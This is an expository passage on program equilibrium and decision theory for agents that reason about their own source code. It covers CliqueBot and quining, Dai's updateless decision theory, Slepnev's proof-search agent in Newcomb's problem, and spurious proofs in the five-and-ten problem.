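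Peters and Szentes replace programs with contracts. Each contract is a formula of arithmetic that determines its signer's permitted actions from the code numbers of the other contracts. The formula need not be computable, so it always has a definite value, whereas a program might never stop. The published version, Peters and Szentes (2012), covers games in which players have private information. They prove a folk theorem for the case where everyone knows all the relevant facts. With private information, contracts can in general support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

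### Who had the idea

Several people arrived at this idea separately. R. P. McAfee, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, proved in an unpublished 1984 paper that a program can recognise its own text, and applied the result to the prisoner's dilemma. Ken Binmore suggested studying games between players whose Gödel numbers, which encode their programs, are written on their foreheads. Later work on program games, such as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cites Binmore's 1987 article *Modeling Rational Players*.

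Howard credits Binmore with the idea that players might recognise types of program rather than individuals. To show that self-recognition is possible, Howard wrote a BASIC program with 18 working lines, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a final `END`. It reads another program line by line and prints "Same Program" or "Different Program". He learned of McAfee's result just before his own paper went to print and added a note about it.

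Ariel Rubinstein also discussed such programs in 1998. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) lists him with McAfee and Howard as early sources for games in which players submit programs. Tennenholtz gave the general definition of program equilibrium and the folk theorem in 2004, though he cites neither McAfee's paper nor Howard's. He traced the idea to von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design and to the principle that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its blueprint in the same two ways.

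Contributors to LessWrong later rediscovered the result and called it "quining cooperation". In their version, the program obtains its own text by quining, whereas Tennenholtz's language provides a keyword for this. In 2012, one contributor was writing up the result as a paper when they accidentally came across the earlier papers by Tennenholtz, Fortnow, and Peters and Szentes. The contributor had already searched the literature and asked a mathematician to do the same, but neither had found these papers.

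### Is it still the prisoner's dilemma?

All of these results assume that the code a program reads is the code its opponent runs. Suppose B could show A the text of CliqueBot and secretly run "always defect". A's CliqueBot would find a match and cooperate, and B would earn 4 while A earned 0. A could use the same trick, so neither player would learn anything from the text they were shown. They would be back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about people who can see one another's intentions: why should anyone expect a player to carry out an intention when the player would gain by ignoring it?

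Critics are right that the program game is not the prisoner's dilemma, since it has different strategies and an extra rule about what the players can know and change. CliqueBot shows that players can cooperate when they can make binding commitments that depend on each other's commitments. It does not refute the argument that defection dominates in the original game.

The extra rule amounts to three guarantees. The text each program reads must be the text that runs, under an interpreter whose behavior both players know. Players may not replace their programs after submitting them. The move a program returns must count as its player's move. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs the submitted files. In the setting of Peters and Szentes, a legal system offers redress if someone breaks a contract.

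Whoever provides these guarantees does not have to favour cooperation or even know the payoffs, since the same rules bind a player who submits "always defect". Binding commitments can sustain cooperation only if they depend on what the other player has committed to, because a player who commits to cooperate unconditionally earns 0 against a defector.

A false label could cause the same trouble in nature. Biologists have considered a gene that gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also makes them altruistic towards others with the label. A mutant with the beard but without the altruism could exploit the rest. Howard mentions this "green-beard effect" when he considers whether organisms cooperate by recognising each other's genetic code. He describes his own model as the extreme case in which the label is the gene itself, so mutants cannot exploit it. In the program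 game, this protection holds only if each program runs the code it displays.

Some agreements between people or between governments have a similar structure. Pennsylvania exempts workers who live in another state from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvania's residents unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no incentive to do the same, so each law has to depend on the other. Peters and Szentes define a reciprocal law as one that exempts residents of any state with a reciprocal law, and use the technique behind quining to turn this circular definition into a finite text. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two other examples of conditional commitments: ordinary contracts, which each party must honour as long as the other does, and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price.

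The program game is also a reasonable model of designing software agents and then letting them act. The designer commits by choosing the program, and the program can't revise that commitment later unless the designer wrote it to do so. Whether the program's opponents can verify its code is a separate, practical question.

Howard also answers the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, with no conflict for cooperation to resolve. He notes that one can write two different programs, P and Q, such that P cooperates only with Q and Q only with P. If one player submits P and the other submits Q, both earn 3, and either would earn at most 1 by switching to another program. The equilibrium is the same as before, but the programs have different texts and neither recognises copies of itself. Identical programs can also belong to players with opposed interests,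 as in the lopsided agreement, where changing the probabilities can help B at A's expense.

The two machines in the first section of this report have no shared computer or court to confirm what code each one is running. Each program relies on a description of the situation that includes the text of both programs. If that description is wrong about the other machine, a program can find its own text listed for that machine, cooperate, and earn 0.

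## How does an agent find its copies in a model of the world?

CliqueBot receives its opponent's source code as a separate input, so it already knows which text to compare with its own. An agent that reasons about its whole environment has to search a long description, in which copies of it may occur anywhere among unrelated programs. After finding them, it still has to work out how their outputs affect the things it cares about.

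Decision theorists simplify the problem by writing the environment as a *world program*. This program contains the agent's computation and returns the agent's *utility*, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the two machines in the first section, the world program runs the agent's code twice, looks up the two moves in the payoff table, and returns machine A's payoff. The agent has the text of the world program and tries to choose the output that gives the highest utility.

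### Dai's proposal

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent with source code S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. The agent can't choose Y by working out what S would return, because S is the procedure Dai is trying to design.

S contains a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, because the agent may be unsure which program describes its world, or may care about several. It also contains a utility function, which assigns a number to every way in which these programs could run. When the input X arrives, S does the following:

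1. It takes one possible output, Y, and supposes that S returns Y on input X. Every part of P1, P2, P3 and so on that runs S on X then receives Y.
2. It works out how each program would continue from there. It usually can't do this with certainty, so it assigns probabilities to the possible *execution histories*, which are records of everything the programs do as they run.
3. It multiplies the utility of each combination of histories by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the expected utility of Y.
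4. It repeats these steps for every other possible output and returns the one with the highest expected utility.

If *E* stands for one combination of histories, *P*<sub>Y</sub>(*E*) for its probability when S returns Y, and *U*(*E*) for its utility, then S returns the Y that maximizes

Σ *P*<sub>Y</sub>(*E*) · *U*(*E*).

Suppose the agent cares about two world programs and receives the same input in both. In P1 it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that receives the same input, and in P2 it plays against a program that always defects. It gives P1 a weight of *w* and P2 a weight of 1 − *w*. Cooperating earns 3 in P1 and 0 in P2, for an expected utility of 3*w*. Defecting earns 1 in both. The agent therefore cooperates if *w* is greater than one third. It doesn't first decide which world it is in, because it will return the same output in both.

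Dai leaves the reasoning about consequences to a component he calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and doesn't explain how it works. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the theory in formal notation and points out that the formalism doesn't specify how far this component can inspect the source code of the world programs. Dai's proposal therefore describes what the agent does with its copies but doesn't explain how it finds them.

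His examples make this gap easy to miss, because their world programs contain calls such as `S("heads")`. One reader took S for a marker that the author of a problem places wherever the agent occurs. On this reading, the agent doesn't search for copies, so it would ignore another program T in the world that had the same source code as S.

Dai replied that S stands for the agent's actual source code, which the agent knows by a quining trick. The world program he intended has the agent's full text in place of each S. The same long passage therefore appears in several places, with nothing to mark it as the agent, but an agent that has its own source code can recognise it. Dai added that the agent should handle its copies implicitly, while working out the consequences of an output, and that he knew of problems with this approach but could not solve them.

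### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaces Dai's unspecified component with a search for mathematical proofs. In his version, `world()` is a program that calls `agent()` and returns a utility, and `agent()` is a program that returns a number standing for an action. Neither program takes input or uses random numbers, and `agent()` has the source code of both. Slepnev aims to write a single `agent()` that makes many different `world()` programs return a high utility, without knowing in advance which one it will face.

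His agent works as follows:

1. It goes through every possible proof up to some maximum length and keeps those that prove a statement of the form "`agent()==A` implies `world()==U`", where A is an action and U is a utility.
2. Among the statements it has proved, it finds the one with the largest U.
3. It returns the A from that statement.

A proof is a text in which every step follows from earlier steps or from axioms by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. The agent will take only one action, so most of these statements concern actions it will not take. The method relies on the agent being unable to prove in advance what it will do. Otherwise, it could find valid but misleading proofs about the other actions.

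The source code of `agent()` includes the text of `world()`, which in turn includes the source code of `agent()`, so it seems that each must be longer than the other. Quining solves this problem too. The agent can store the text of `world()` with gaps where its own source code belongs, rebuild its source code from a template, and use it to fill the gaps. It can then search for proofs about the completed text as it would for any other text.

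The agent never runs `world()`. If it did, `world()` would call `agent()`, which would run `world()` again, and so on forever. The proof search always ends because there are only finitely many texts up to the maximum length. If the agent finds no proof of the right form, it can return a default action, such as 0.

### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev tests the method on *Newcomb's problem*. You face two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the second, because taking only that box is strong evidence that it contains the million.

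In Python, Slepnev's world program looks like this:

```python
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Action 1 means taking only the second box, and action 2 means taking both. The first call to `agent()` stands for the prediction and the second for the choice.

If `agent()` returns 1, then `box2` is 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and `world()` returns 1,000,000. If `agent()` returns 2, then `box2` is 0, the last line adds 1,000, and `world()` returns 1,000. Both arguments are short enough to turn into formal proofs, so the agent finds the proofs and returns 1.

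The causal argument for taking both boxes holds the first call fixed and changes only the second. No proof about this program can do that, because both calls run `agent()` without any input and so have the same value. The proofs don't depend on how `agent()` works, and Slepnev notes that the agent can find them without looking at its own source code. The agent needs its source code when its computation appears in the world under another name.

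### The prisoner's dilemma with two calls

For the prisoner's dilemma, let 1 mean "cooperate" and 2 mean "defect", and let `payoff_A` look up machine A's payoff in the table from the first section:

```python
def world():
    a = agent()
    b = agent()
    return payoff_A(a, b)
```

If `agent()` returns 1, both machines cooperate and `world()` returns 3. If `agent()` returns 2, both defect and `world()` returns 1. The agent proves both statements and cooperates.

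CliqueBot also cooperates with its copies, but only because its programmer wrote a rule for doing so, whereas Slepnev's agent has no rule about copies. The next table shows what Slepnev's agent does if we change the line that sets machine B's move.

| Line for machine B | Utility of cooperating | Utility of defecting | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b = agent()` | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| `b = 1` | 3 | 4 | Defect |
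| `b = 2` | 0 | 1 | Defect |

The agent cooperates only when its own output determines B's move. When B's move is constant, the agent defects, as the standard theory recommends.

In this world program, the copy on machine B also maximizes A's payoff, because `world()` is part of the source code that both machines run. This doesn't lower B's payoff, since both machines make the same move and receive the same amount. But if the two players had different payoff tables, each would want a world program that returned its own payoff. Their agents would then have different source code and would no longer be copies. In a discussion of his post, Slepnev said that even slightly unequal payoffs would put the agents "back to square one".

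### Limits of the proof search

The method also requires that `world()` depend only on what `agent()` returns, a restriction Slepnev acknowledged after a reader raised it. If `world()` can inspect the agent's source code or count its steps, then no `agent()` can do well in every world, because some worlds could single out its code and penalize it.

The program game from the previous section breaks this rule. Suppose machine B runs CliqueBot, which reads the source code of Slepnev's agent, finds that it differs from its own, and defects. The agent can prove that cooperating would earn 0 and defecting would earn 1, so it defects too. A player who had submitted CliqueBot would have earned 3, but Slepnev's agent can choose only the output of its code, not the code itself.

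The search is also far too slow to use. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> texts of 100 symbols, and useful proofs may be much longer. Slepnev called the method "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might check proofs it finds elsewhere, for example in books on game theory. He wanted to show that an agent with complete knowledge of its own code can still compare different actions.

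### Matching text and inferring dependence

In the examples so far, a much simpler agent would work equally well. It could replace every call to `agent()` in the world program with a candidate action, run the resulting program, and choose the action that gives the highest utility. When a reader suggested this, Slepnev agreed that his method adds little in such cases. The two methods differ when the world contains the agent's computation in a form that the agent can't recognise by name or text.

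Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes one call in Newcomb's problem to produce such a case:

```python
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor now runs `agent2()`, a program that is functionally equivalent to `agent()` but has different source code. An agent that looks only for its own source code finds only the call in the last line and treats `agent2()` as a fixed part of the world. Taking both boxes seems better by $1,000, whatever `agent2()` returns. The agent therefore takes both boxes, but the predictor has predicted this by running `agent2()`, so the agent gets $1,000.

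An agent that searches for proofs can do better if it can show that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number. It can then prove that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000 and that returning 2 leads to 1,000, just as in the original problem. If the proof of equivalence is longer than the maximum length, the agent may find no useful statement and fall back on its default action.

Telling the agent where its action enters the world can mislead it. Nesov considers a program `world3(action)`, which uses `action` for the choice of boxes but still runs `agent2()` for the prediction. The parameter draws attention to the choice, although the prediction matters just as much. He recommends replacing the parameter with `agent()`, which makes `world3` equivalent to `world2`, and then working out from scratch how the result depends on the agent.

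Programs like `world()` and `world2()` take no input, so their code already determines what they return. Nesov argues that an agent can still control such a program, because the agent doesn't yet know the result and its decision is one of the facts that determine it. When the agent decides what `agent()` returns, it also decides whatever follows from that, anywhere in the program. He calls this *ambient control* and describes the agent as being at first "nowhere and everywhere", since part of its work is to find out what it controls.

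In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov described a more extreme version. The world program for Newcomb's problem calls `agent1()` and `agent2()`, while the agent knows its own source code as `agent3()`. The text of `agent3()` doesn't appear in the world program, which would suggest that the agent has no influence on its world. But if the agent can prove that `agent1()` and `agent2()` both return what `agent3()` returns, it can choose as it did in the original problem.

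Quining helps with these proofs as well as with comparing texts, because an agent usually has to know what `agent3()` is to prove that `agent1()` is equivalent to it. The proof is easiest when the two texts match.

A text search can also report false matches. For example, a world program might store the agent's source code in a backup file that never runs. The search would match that file, but the agent's choice has no effect through it. An agent that searches for proofs about `world()` has no reason to treat the file as a copy, because the file doesn't affect the utility.

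Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses both proof search and graphical models. A graphical model represents each dependence as an arrow between two variables, so someone has to identify the dependences before the agent can use the graph. With proof search, the agent can infer them from the text of the world program, if the proofs are short enough.

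### Copies that receive different inputs

Slepnev's `agent()` takes no input, so all its copies return the same action. In Dai's theory, copies may receive different inputs and return different outputs.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. The world program draws the balls one at a time, without putting them back. Before each draw, it runs S on the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball will be red. The agent's score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent cares about its average score over all possible orders of the balls.

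Suppose the list contains one red ball. Among the orders that begin with red, four ninths continue with another red ball, so the best answer is 4/9. In the orders that begin with white, the world program never runs S on this list, so the answer can't affect the score and the agent can ignore those orders. Updating on the evidence would give the same prediction, although S contains no rule for updating.

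An agent can't always ignore the worlds in which it doesn't receive its current input. Dai's other example is *counterfactual mugging*, in which an imaginary predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100 and learns that the coin landed heads.

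If the agent considers only worlds where the coin landed heads, it will refuse to pay, because it prefers $100 to nothing. Dai's agent also considers the program for tails. That program contains Omega's prediction of what S returns on the input "heads", so the agent's answer may affect it. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. Paying is worthwhile if it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment, because 1% of $10,000 is $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this as making the decision you would have liked to commit to beforehand.

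In both examples, the agent can choose its output for one input without considering what it would return for another. The urn score is a sum with a separate term for each prediction, so improving one prediction doesn't change which others are best. In counterfactual mugging, only the answer to "heads" matters.

### Two numbered copies

In 2010 Dai described a case where choosing one output at a time fails. Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B, without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

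Write S(1) and S(2) for the outputs of the two copies. In the original version of UDT, the copy with number 1 compares S(1) = A with S(1) = B, so it needs to know what each would imply about S(2). None of the natural assumptions helps:

- Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Both options then appear to earn nothing, although the copies could earn $10 each.
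- Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options now appear to earn $10, so the agent may as well choose A. The other copy reasons in the same way about its own output and also chooses A, so neither earns anything.
- Suppose that S(2) is equally likely to be A or B, whatever S(1) is. Both options have an expected payoff of $5. This is another tie, and if both copies settle ties by choosing A, they again earn nothing.

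If each copy tossed a coin, they would choose different options half the time and earn $5 each on average. But they can earn $10 every time if they use their numbers.

In Dai's revision, called UDT1.1, the agent chooses a *mapping* from inputs to outputs, which is a complete rule for what to return on each input. When an input arrives, the agent considers every possible mapping (here there are four) and chooses the one with the best consequences, without using the input. It then looks up the output for the input it received.

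| Mapping | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | A | A | $0 |
| *f*₂ | B | B | $0 |
| *f*₃ | A | B | $10 |
| *f*₄ | B | A | $10 |

*f*₃ and *f*₄ are still tied, but each copy now breaks the tie before using its number. Until then, both copies run the same code on the same information, so they choose the same mapping. If they choose *f*₃, copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each earns $10.

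In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a mapping *f* is

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to the combination of histories *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest expected utility and returns *f*\*(X). The calculation of *f*\* doesn't use X, so the agent needs to do it only once, provided that it remembers the result.

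Choosing a mapping from inputs to outputs takes much more computation than choosing a single output if the agent considers every mapping. With *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> mappings. A 10-bit input has 1,024 possible values, so even with two outputs there are 2<sup>1024</sup> mappings, a number with 309 digits.

Some readers of Dai's post thought the original problem was easy, because the copies will earn the $10 if they both think of the natural match, 1 with A and 2 with B. But this solution depends on the labels having a familiar order, and Dai wanted to know whether an agent could find the answer just by reasoning about how its outputs are related. In UDT1.1 the copies don't need an outside convention, because their shared source code determines the order in which they consider the mappings.

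Another participant objected that the original theory can handle the case with a suitable mathematical intuition. The intuition could treat the other copy's output as fixed at B on input 1 and at A on input 2. The first copy would then choose A and the second B, so both assumptions would be true. A critic called this cheating, because the designer has chosen the mapping and hidden it in the intuition. The objection shows that an agent can act correctly without comparing whole mappings, but not how it could arrive at the right intuition by itself.

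Nesov reached a similar idea when a reader asked whether `world()` could give `agent()` a player number. He suggested treating the agent as making one decision, whose result is a program with parameters. The agent makes this decision without regard to its observations, and the resulting program responds to them.

Dai offers his revision as a straightforward solution only when the agents already have the same source code and preferences. Shared preferences matter in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two machines receive the numbers 1 and 2, and both maximize the average of their payoffs. The average is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if both defect. The agent therefore chooses a mapping in which both machines cooperate.

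If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 4 to 8, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the average payoff when only one machine cooperates is now (0 + 8)/2 = 4. The agent chooses a mapping in which one machine cooperates and earns 0 while the other defects and earns 8, which is the best result for copies that care about the average. But if each copy cares only about its own payoff once it has read its number, the copies no longer want the same thing, and the copy assigned to cooperate could earn 1 by defecting.

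## Why does knowing that a copy acts alike help an agent that cannot predict itself?

No single method of analysing source code lets every agent learn which move it will return, and so what its copies will do. But an agent can establish that two programs will return the same move without finding out which move it is, and this is often enough to choose well.

### Why an agent cannot always predict itself

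Suppose someone offers a program, `predict`, that takes the source code of any agent and always returns the move the agent will make. We can write an agent that proves it wrong. Here `me` holds the agent's own source code, which it has by quining:

```python
def contrary():
    if predict(me) == "cooperate":
        return "defect"
    else:
        return "cooperate"
```

This agent defects if `predict` returns "cooperate" and cooperates if it returns "defect", so the prediction is wrong either way. Since we assumed nothing about how `predict` works, any program used as `predict` is wrong about some agent. This is a *diagonal argument*, with the same structure as the proof that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

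*Decision Theories*, a series of LessWrong posts about a tournament between programs, recommends a predictor that returns either a correct answer or "Unknown", since the alternatives are to run forever or to be wrong. If `predict` returns "Unknown" about `contrary`, the agent cooperates. A different program could predict this correctly, but `predict` cannot. The same difficulty can arise when two players each try to deduce what the other will do.

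The argument allows some agents to predict themselves. For example, a program that always defects could easily contain a proof that it does. But an agent can't predict itself by simulating its whole run before it acts. The simulation would need at least one step for each step of the run, and it is only part of the run, so it can't finish in time. To know its move early, an agent needs a shortcut, such as a short proof about its own code, but such proofs turn out to be dangerous.

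### Knowing that two moves are equal

Suppose two computers run the same program to find the 87,653rd digit of pi. You don't know the digit, but you know that both computers will print the same one. You can learn this by comparing the two programs, without calculating any digits.

An agent can reason about its copy in the same way. Let *a* be the agent's move and *b* the move of another program. If the two programs have the same source code and the same input, and neither draws random numbers, then *a* = *b*. Comparing the source code is quick even if running it would take years. Two copies of `contrary` also make the same move, although `predict` is wrong about both.

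To choose a move, the agent needs to know what would follow from each option. For the two machines, it needs the statements "if *a* is 'cooperate', I earn 3" and "if *a* is 'defect', I earn 1". It can derive both from *a* = *b* and the payoff table without knowing what *a* is. The agent then compares 3 with 1 and returns "cooperate". It learns its own move and its copy's only after making this comparison.

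### How the equality changes the payoffs

In the causal calculation from the first section, the other machine cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 3*p*, so defecting is always better by 1.

If the other machine runs a copy, the agent can no longer use the same *p* in both calculations. The copy is certain to make the same choice as the agent, so *p* is 1 in the first formula, where the agent cooperates, and 0 in the second, where it defects.

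| Agent's move | The other machine is independent | The other machine runs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3*p* | 3 |
| Defect | 1 + 3*p* | 1 |

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same comparison with slightly different payoffs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They point out that a player who uses one fixed *p* against a copy is considering impossible outcomes, in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. Causal decision theorists defend the fixed *p*, for reasons given later in this section.

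An agent may also be unsure whether it faces a copy. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent is a copy, and suppose that an opponent that isn't a copy cooperates with probability *p*, independently of the agent's move. The expected payoffs are then:

- Cooperate: 3*q* + (1 − *q*) · 3*p*
- Defect: *q* + (1 − *q*) · (1 + 3*p*)

The expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting is 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, so cooperating is better when *q* is greater than one third. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 2 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent opponent. The loss is the same whatever the independent opponent does, so *p* drops out. If *q* and *p* are both one half, cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 1.75.

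Setting *p* = 0 in this result gives the case from the previous section, where the other possible opponent always defected. The result also agrees with the first section, where an evidential decision theorist cooperated if the two moves had more than a two-thirds chance of matching. An independent opponent that cooperates half the time matches the agent's move half the time, so if *q* is one third, the overall chance of a match is 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

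The threshold for *q*, the probability that the other player is a copy, depends on the payoffs. In Soares and Fallenstein's table, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains the agent 1 against a copy and loses it 1 against anyone else, so cooperating is better only if *q* is greater than one half.

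### Deriving cooperation or writing it in

CliqueBot follows its built-in rule whatever the payoffs are. If we reduce the payoff for joint cooperation from 3 to 0.5, two CliqueBots still cooperate and earn 0.5 each. An agent that derives its move from the payoffs compares 0.5 with the payoff of 1 for joint defection, and defects.

CliqueBot's rule also applies only when the program can read its opponent's code. If the other machine has an even chance of running the same code, the rule doesn't give an answer, but an agent that calculates expected payoffs can still choose.

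One advantage of CliqueBot is that it can't be misled by a conclusion about itself, because it only compares two texts and never reasons about its own behavior. An agent that derives its move has to consider what would follow from each action, including the ones it won't take.

### A proof that makes itself true

The *five-and-ten problem* shows how this can go wrong. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that knows its own source code and the code of its universe, which returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

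"If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*."

The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields *x* and taking the $10 yields *y*, where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the whole statement is true whatever B is. Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent can reason as follows:

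1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
2. If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is an "if" statement with a false condition. It is therefore true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By *Löb's theorem*, if a formal system can prove that P is true if it has a proof of P, then the system can prove P. The agent's system can prove step 4, so it can prove P. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

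This is a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical error, and P is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because every check confirms that P is true. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory.

Two copies can fail in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each proves "if I defect, I earn 1" and "if I cooperate, I earn 0". Both then defect, and the second statement is true because neither cooperates. Their moves still match, as the equality requires, but each earns 1 instead of 3. *Decision Theories* notes that an agent that uses spurious proofs could defect against itself in this way.

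The example is slightly unfair, because this agent takes the $5 as soon as it finds a suitable proof and takes the $10 only by default. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges this and considers a fairer agent, which searches for proofs about what each action would yield, shortest first, and then takes the better action. That agent takes the $10, because it can prove very quickly that each bill is worth its face value. But in a universe that is harder to predict, the genuine proofs are longer while the spurious ones are not much longer, so the agent may find a spurious proof first.

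Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that to reason from "a proof exists" to "I will find it and act on it", an agent must also know something about the order in which it searches. For instance, it must know that it would find a proof that the $10 bill brings $0 before one that the bill brings $10. So the danger comes from the agent's knowledge of its own search order, which it could learn by studying its code.

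### Repairs that do not work

*Decision Theories* explains why it doesn't work to forbid the agent to use any proof that includes a statement about its own action. A formal system can encode statements about the agent as statements about numbers, as the diagonal lemma does, and no program can recognise every such encoding. So the agent could derive its own action without any step that openly mentions it.

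Relying on the genuine proofs to come first is also unsafe if someone else can influence the search. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* considers an agent that receives a proof as input, checks its validity, and takes the recommended action. This check doesn't protect the agent, because a spurious proof is valid, so an opponent who supplies the proof could make the agent choose badly.

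Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the problem either. The usual formula for the probability of B given A divides the probability of "A and B" by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the formula gives 0/0 for every consequence of taking it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this doesn't have to make the conditional probability undefined, and points out that others have long argued against defining conditional probability only by this ratio. An agent could therefore have definite conditional probabilities for actions it is certain not to take, but it would still need some reason to assign sensible ones.

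Leaving the agent slightly unsure of its action is not enough either. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it goes right, it is probably damaged, and damage would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to be a disaster and keeps going left, although the right path itself may be good.

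A designer could make the agent occasionally try a random action and learn from the results. This helps if the agent plays similar games many times and can't predict when it is about to experiment. But an action may have different consequences when an agent takes it unpredictably than when others can predict it. Suppose an interviewer who can read an applicant's source code wants to hire an honest security guard. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. If the applicant concludes that theft is worthwhile and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and refuse to hire the applicant.

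### Doing what one can prove one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule that does stop spurious proofs, and Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) contains a proof that it works. The agent follows these steps:

1. For each action, it asks whether its formal system proves that it will not take that action. If so, it takes the action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action A, it looks for a utility U such that the system proves "if I take A, the utility is U". If it can't find one for some action, it gives up.
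3. It takes the action with the highest utility it has found.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the formal system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, it can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would then take the $10 and make the proven statement false. The same holds for the $5. The first step therefore never applies, but including it in the code keeps the system from proving what the agent won't do.

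This rules out the spurious proof. The system can prove "if I take the $10, I get $10" from the universe's code alone. If it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get $0", it could combine the two to prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. No proof of that exists, so the system proves only the genuine utilities, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the $10. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the system likewise proves only the genuine utilities, 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both copies cooperate.

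The proof requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses it to find out whether a proof exists, by checking whether a program that searches for one will stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every statement. An agent with a limited search would find only the proofs within its limit, so Slepnev's argument doesn't apply to it without changes.

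Benson-Tilsen describes other drawbacks of the rule. The agent deliberately prevents itself from learning what it will do. It isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. One could tell the agent to take any action that has probability 0, but in one leading framework this might raise the probability only to an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than every positive fraction.

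The rule could also cause harm if the formal system has a false axiom. The system may then prove that the agent will never take some disastrous action, and the rule will make the agent take it. This can't happen if the system is sound, but the agent has to rely on that soundness without being able to prove it.

Even so, some version of the rule may be hard to avoid. Benson-Tilsen studies agents that have a halting oracle and check possible utilities for each action in a fixed order, keeping the first one they can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that such an agent takes the $5 if it first checks whether the $5 bill brings $5 and whether the $10 bill brings $0. Benson-Tilsen proves that, to be sure of the best result, these agents must start by checking whether each action brings infinite utility, or at least the highest utility possible. An agent could prove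 that an action brings infinite utility only if it doesn't take the action, but finding that proof would make it take the action. This initial check is Nesov's rule in another form. The proof does not cover agents that reason in other ways.

Even with an oracle, Slepnev had no solution for games where players have different payoffs, which his earlier agent couldn't handle either. The agent also needs a proof of its actions' consequences, and in many of these games there may not be one.

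People take the $10 without these techniques. *Embedded Agency* suggests that someone who is certain of taking the $10 might imagine taking the $5 and think, "I'd have to be blind!" The thought is odd but harmless, since taking the $5 still looks worse. Nobody has yet turned this ability into a general rule for formal agents.

### Can a choice settle a move that it does not cause?

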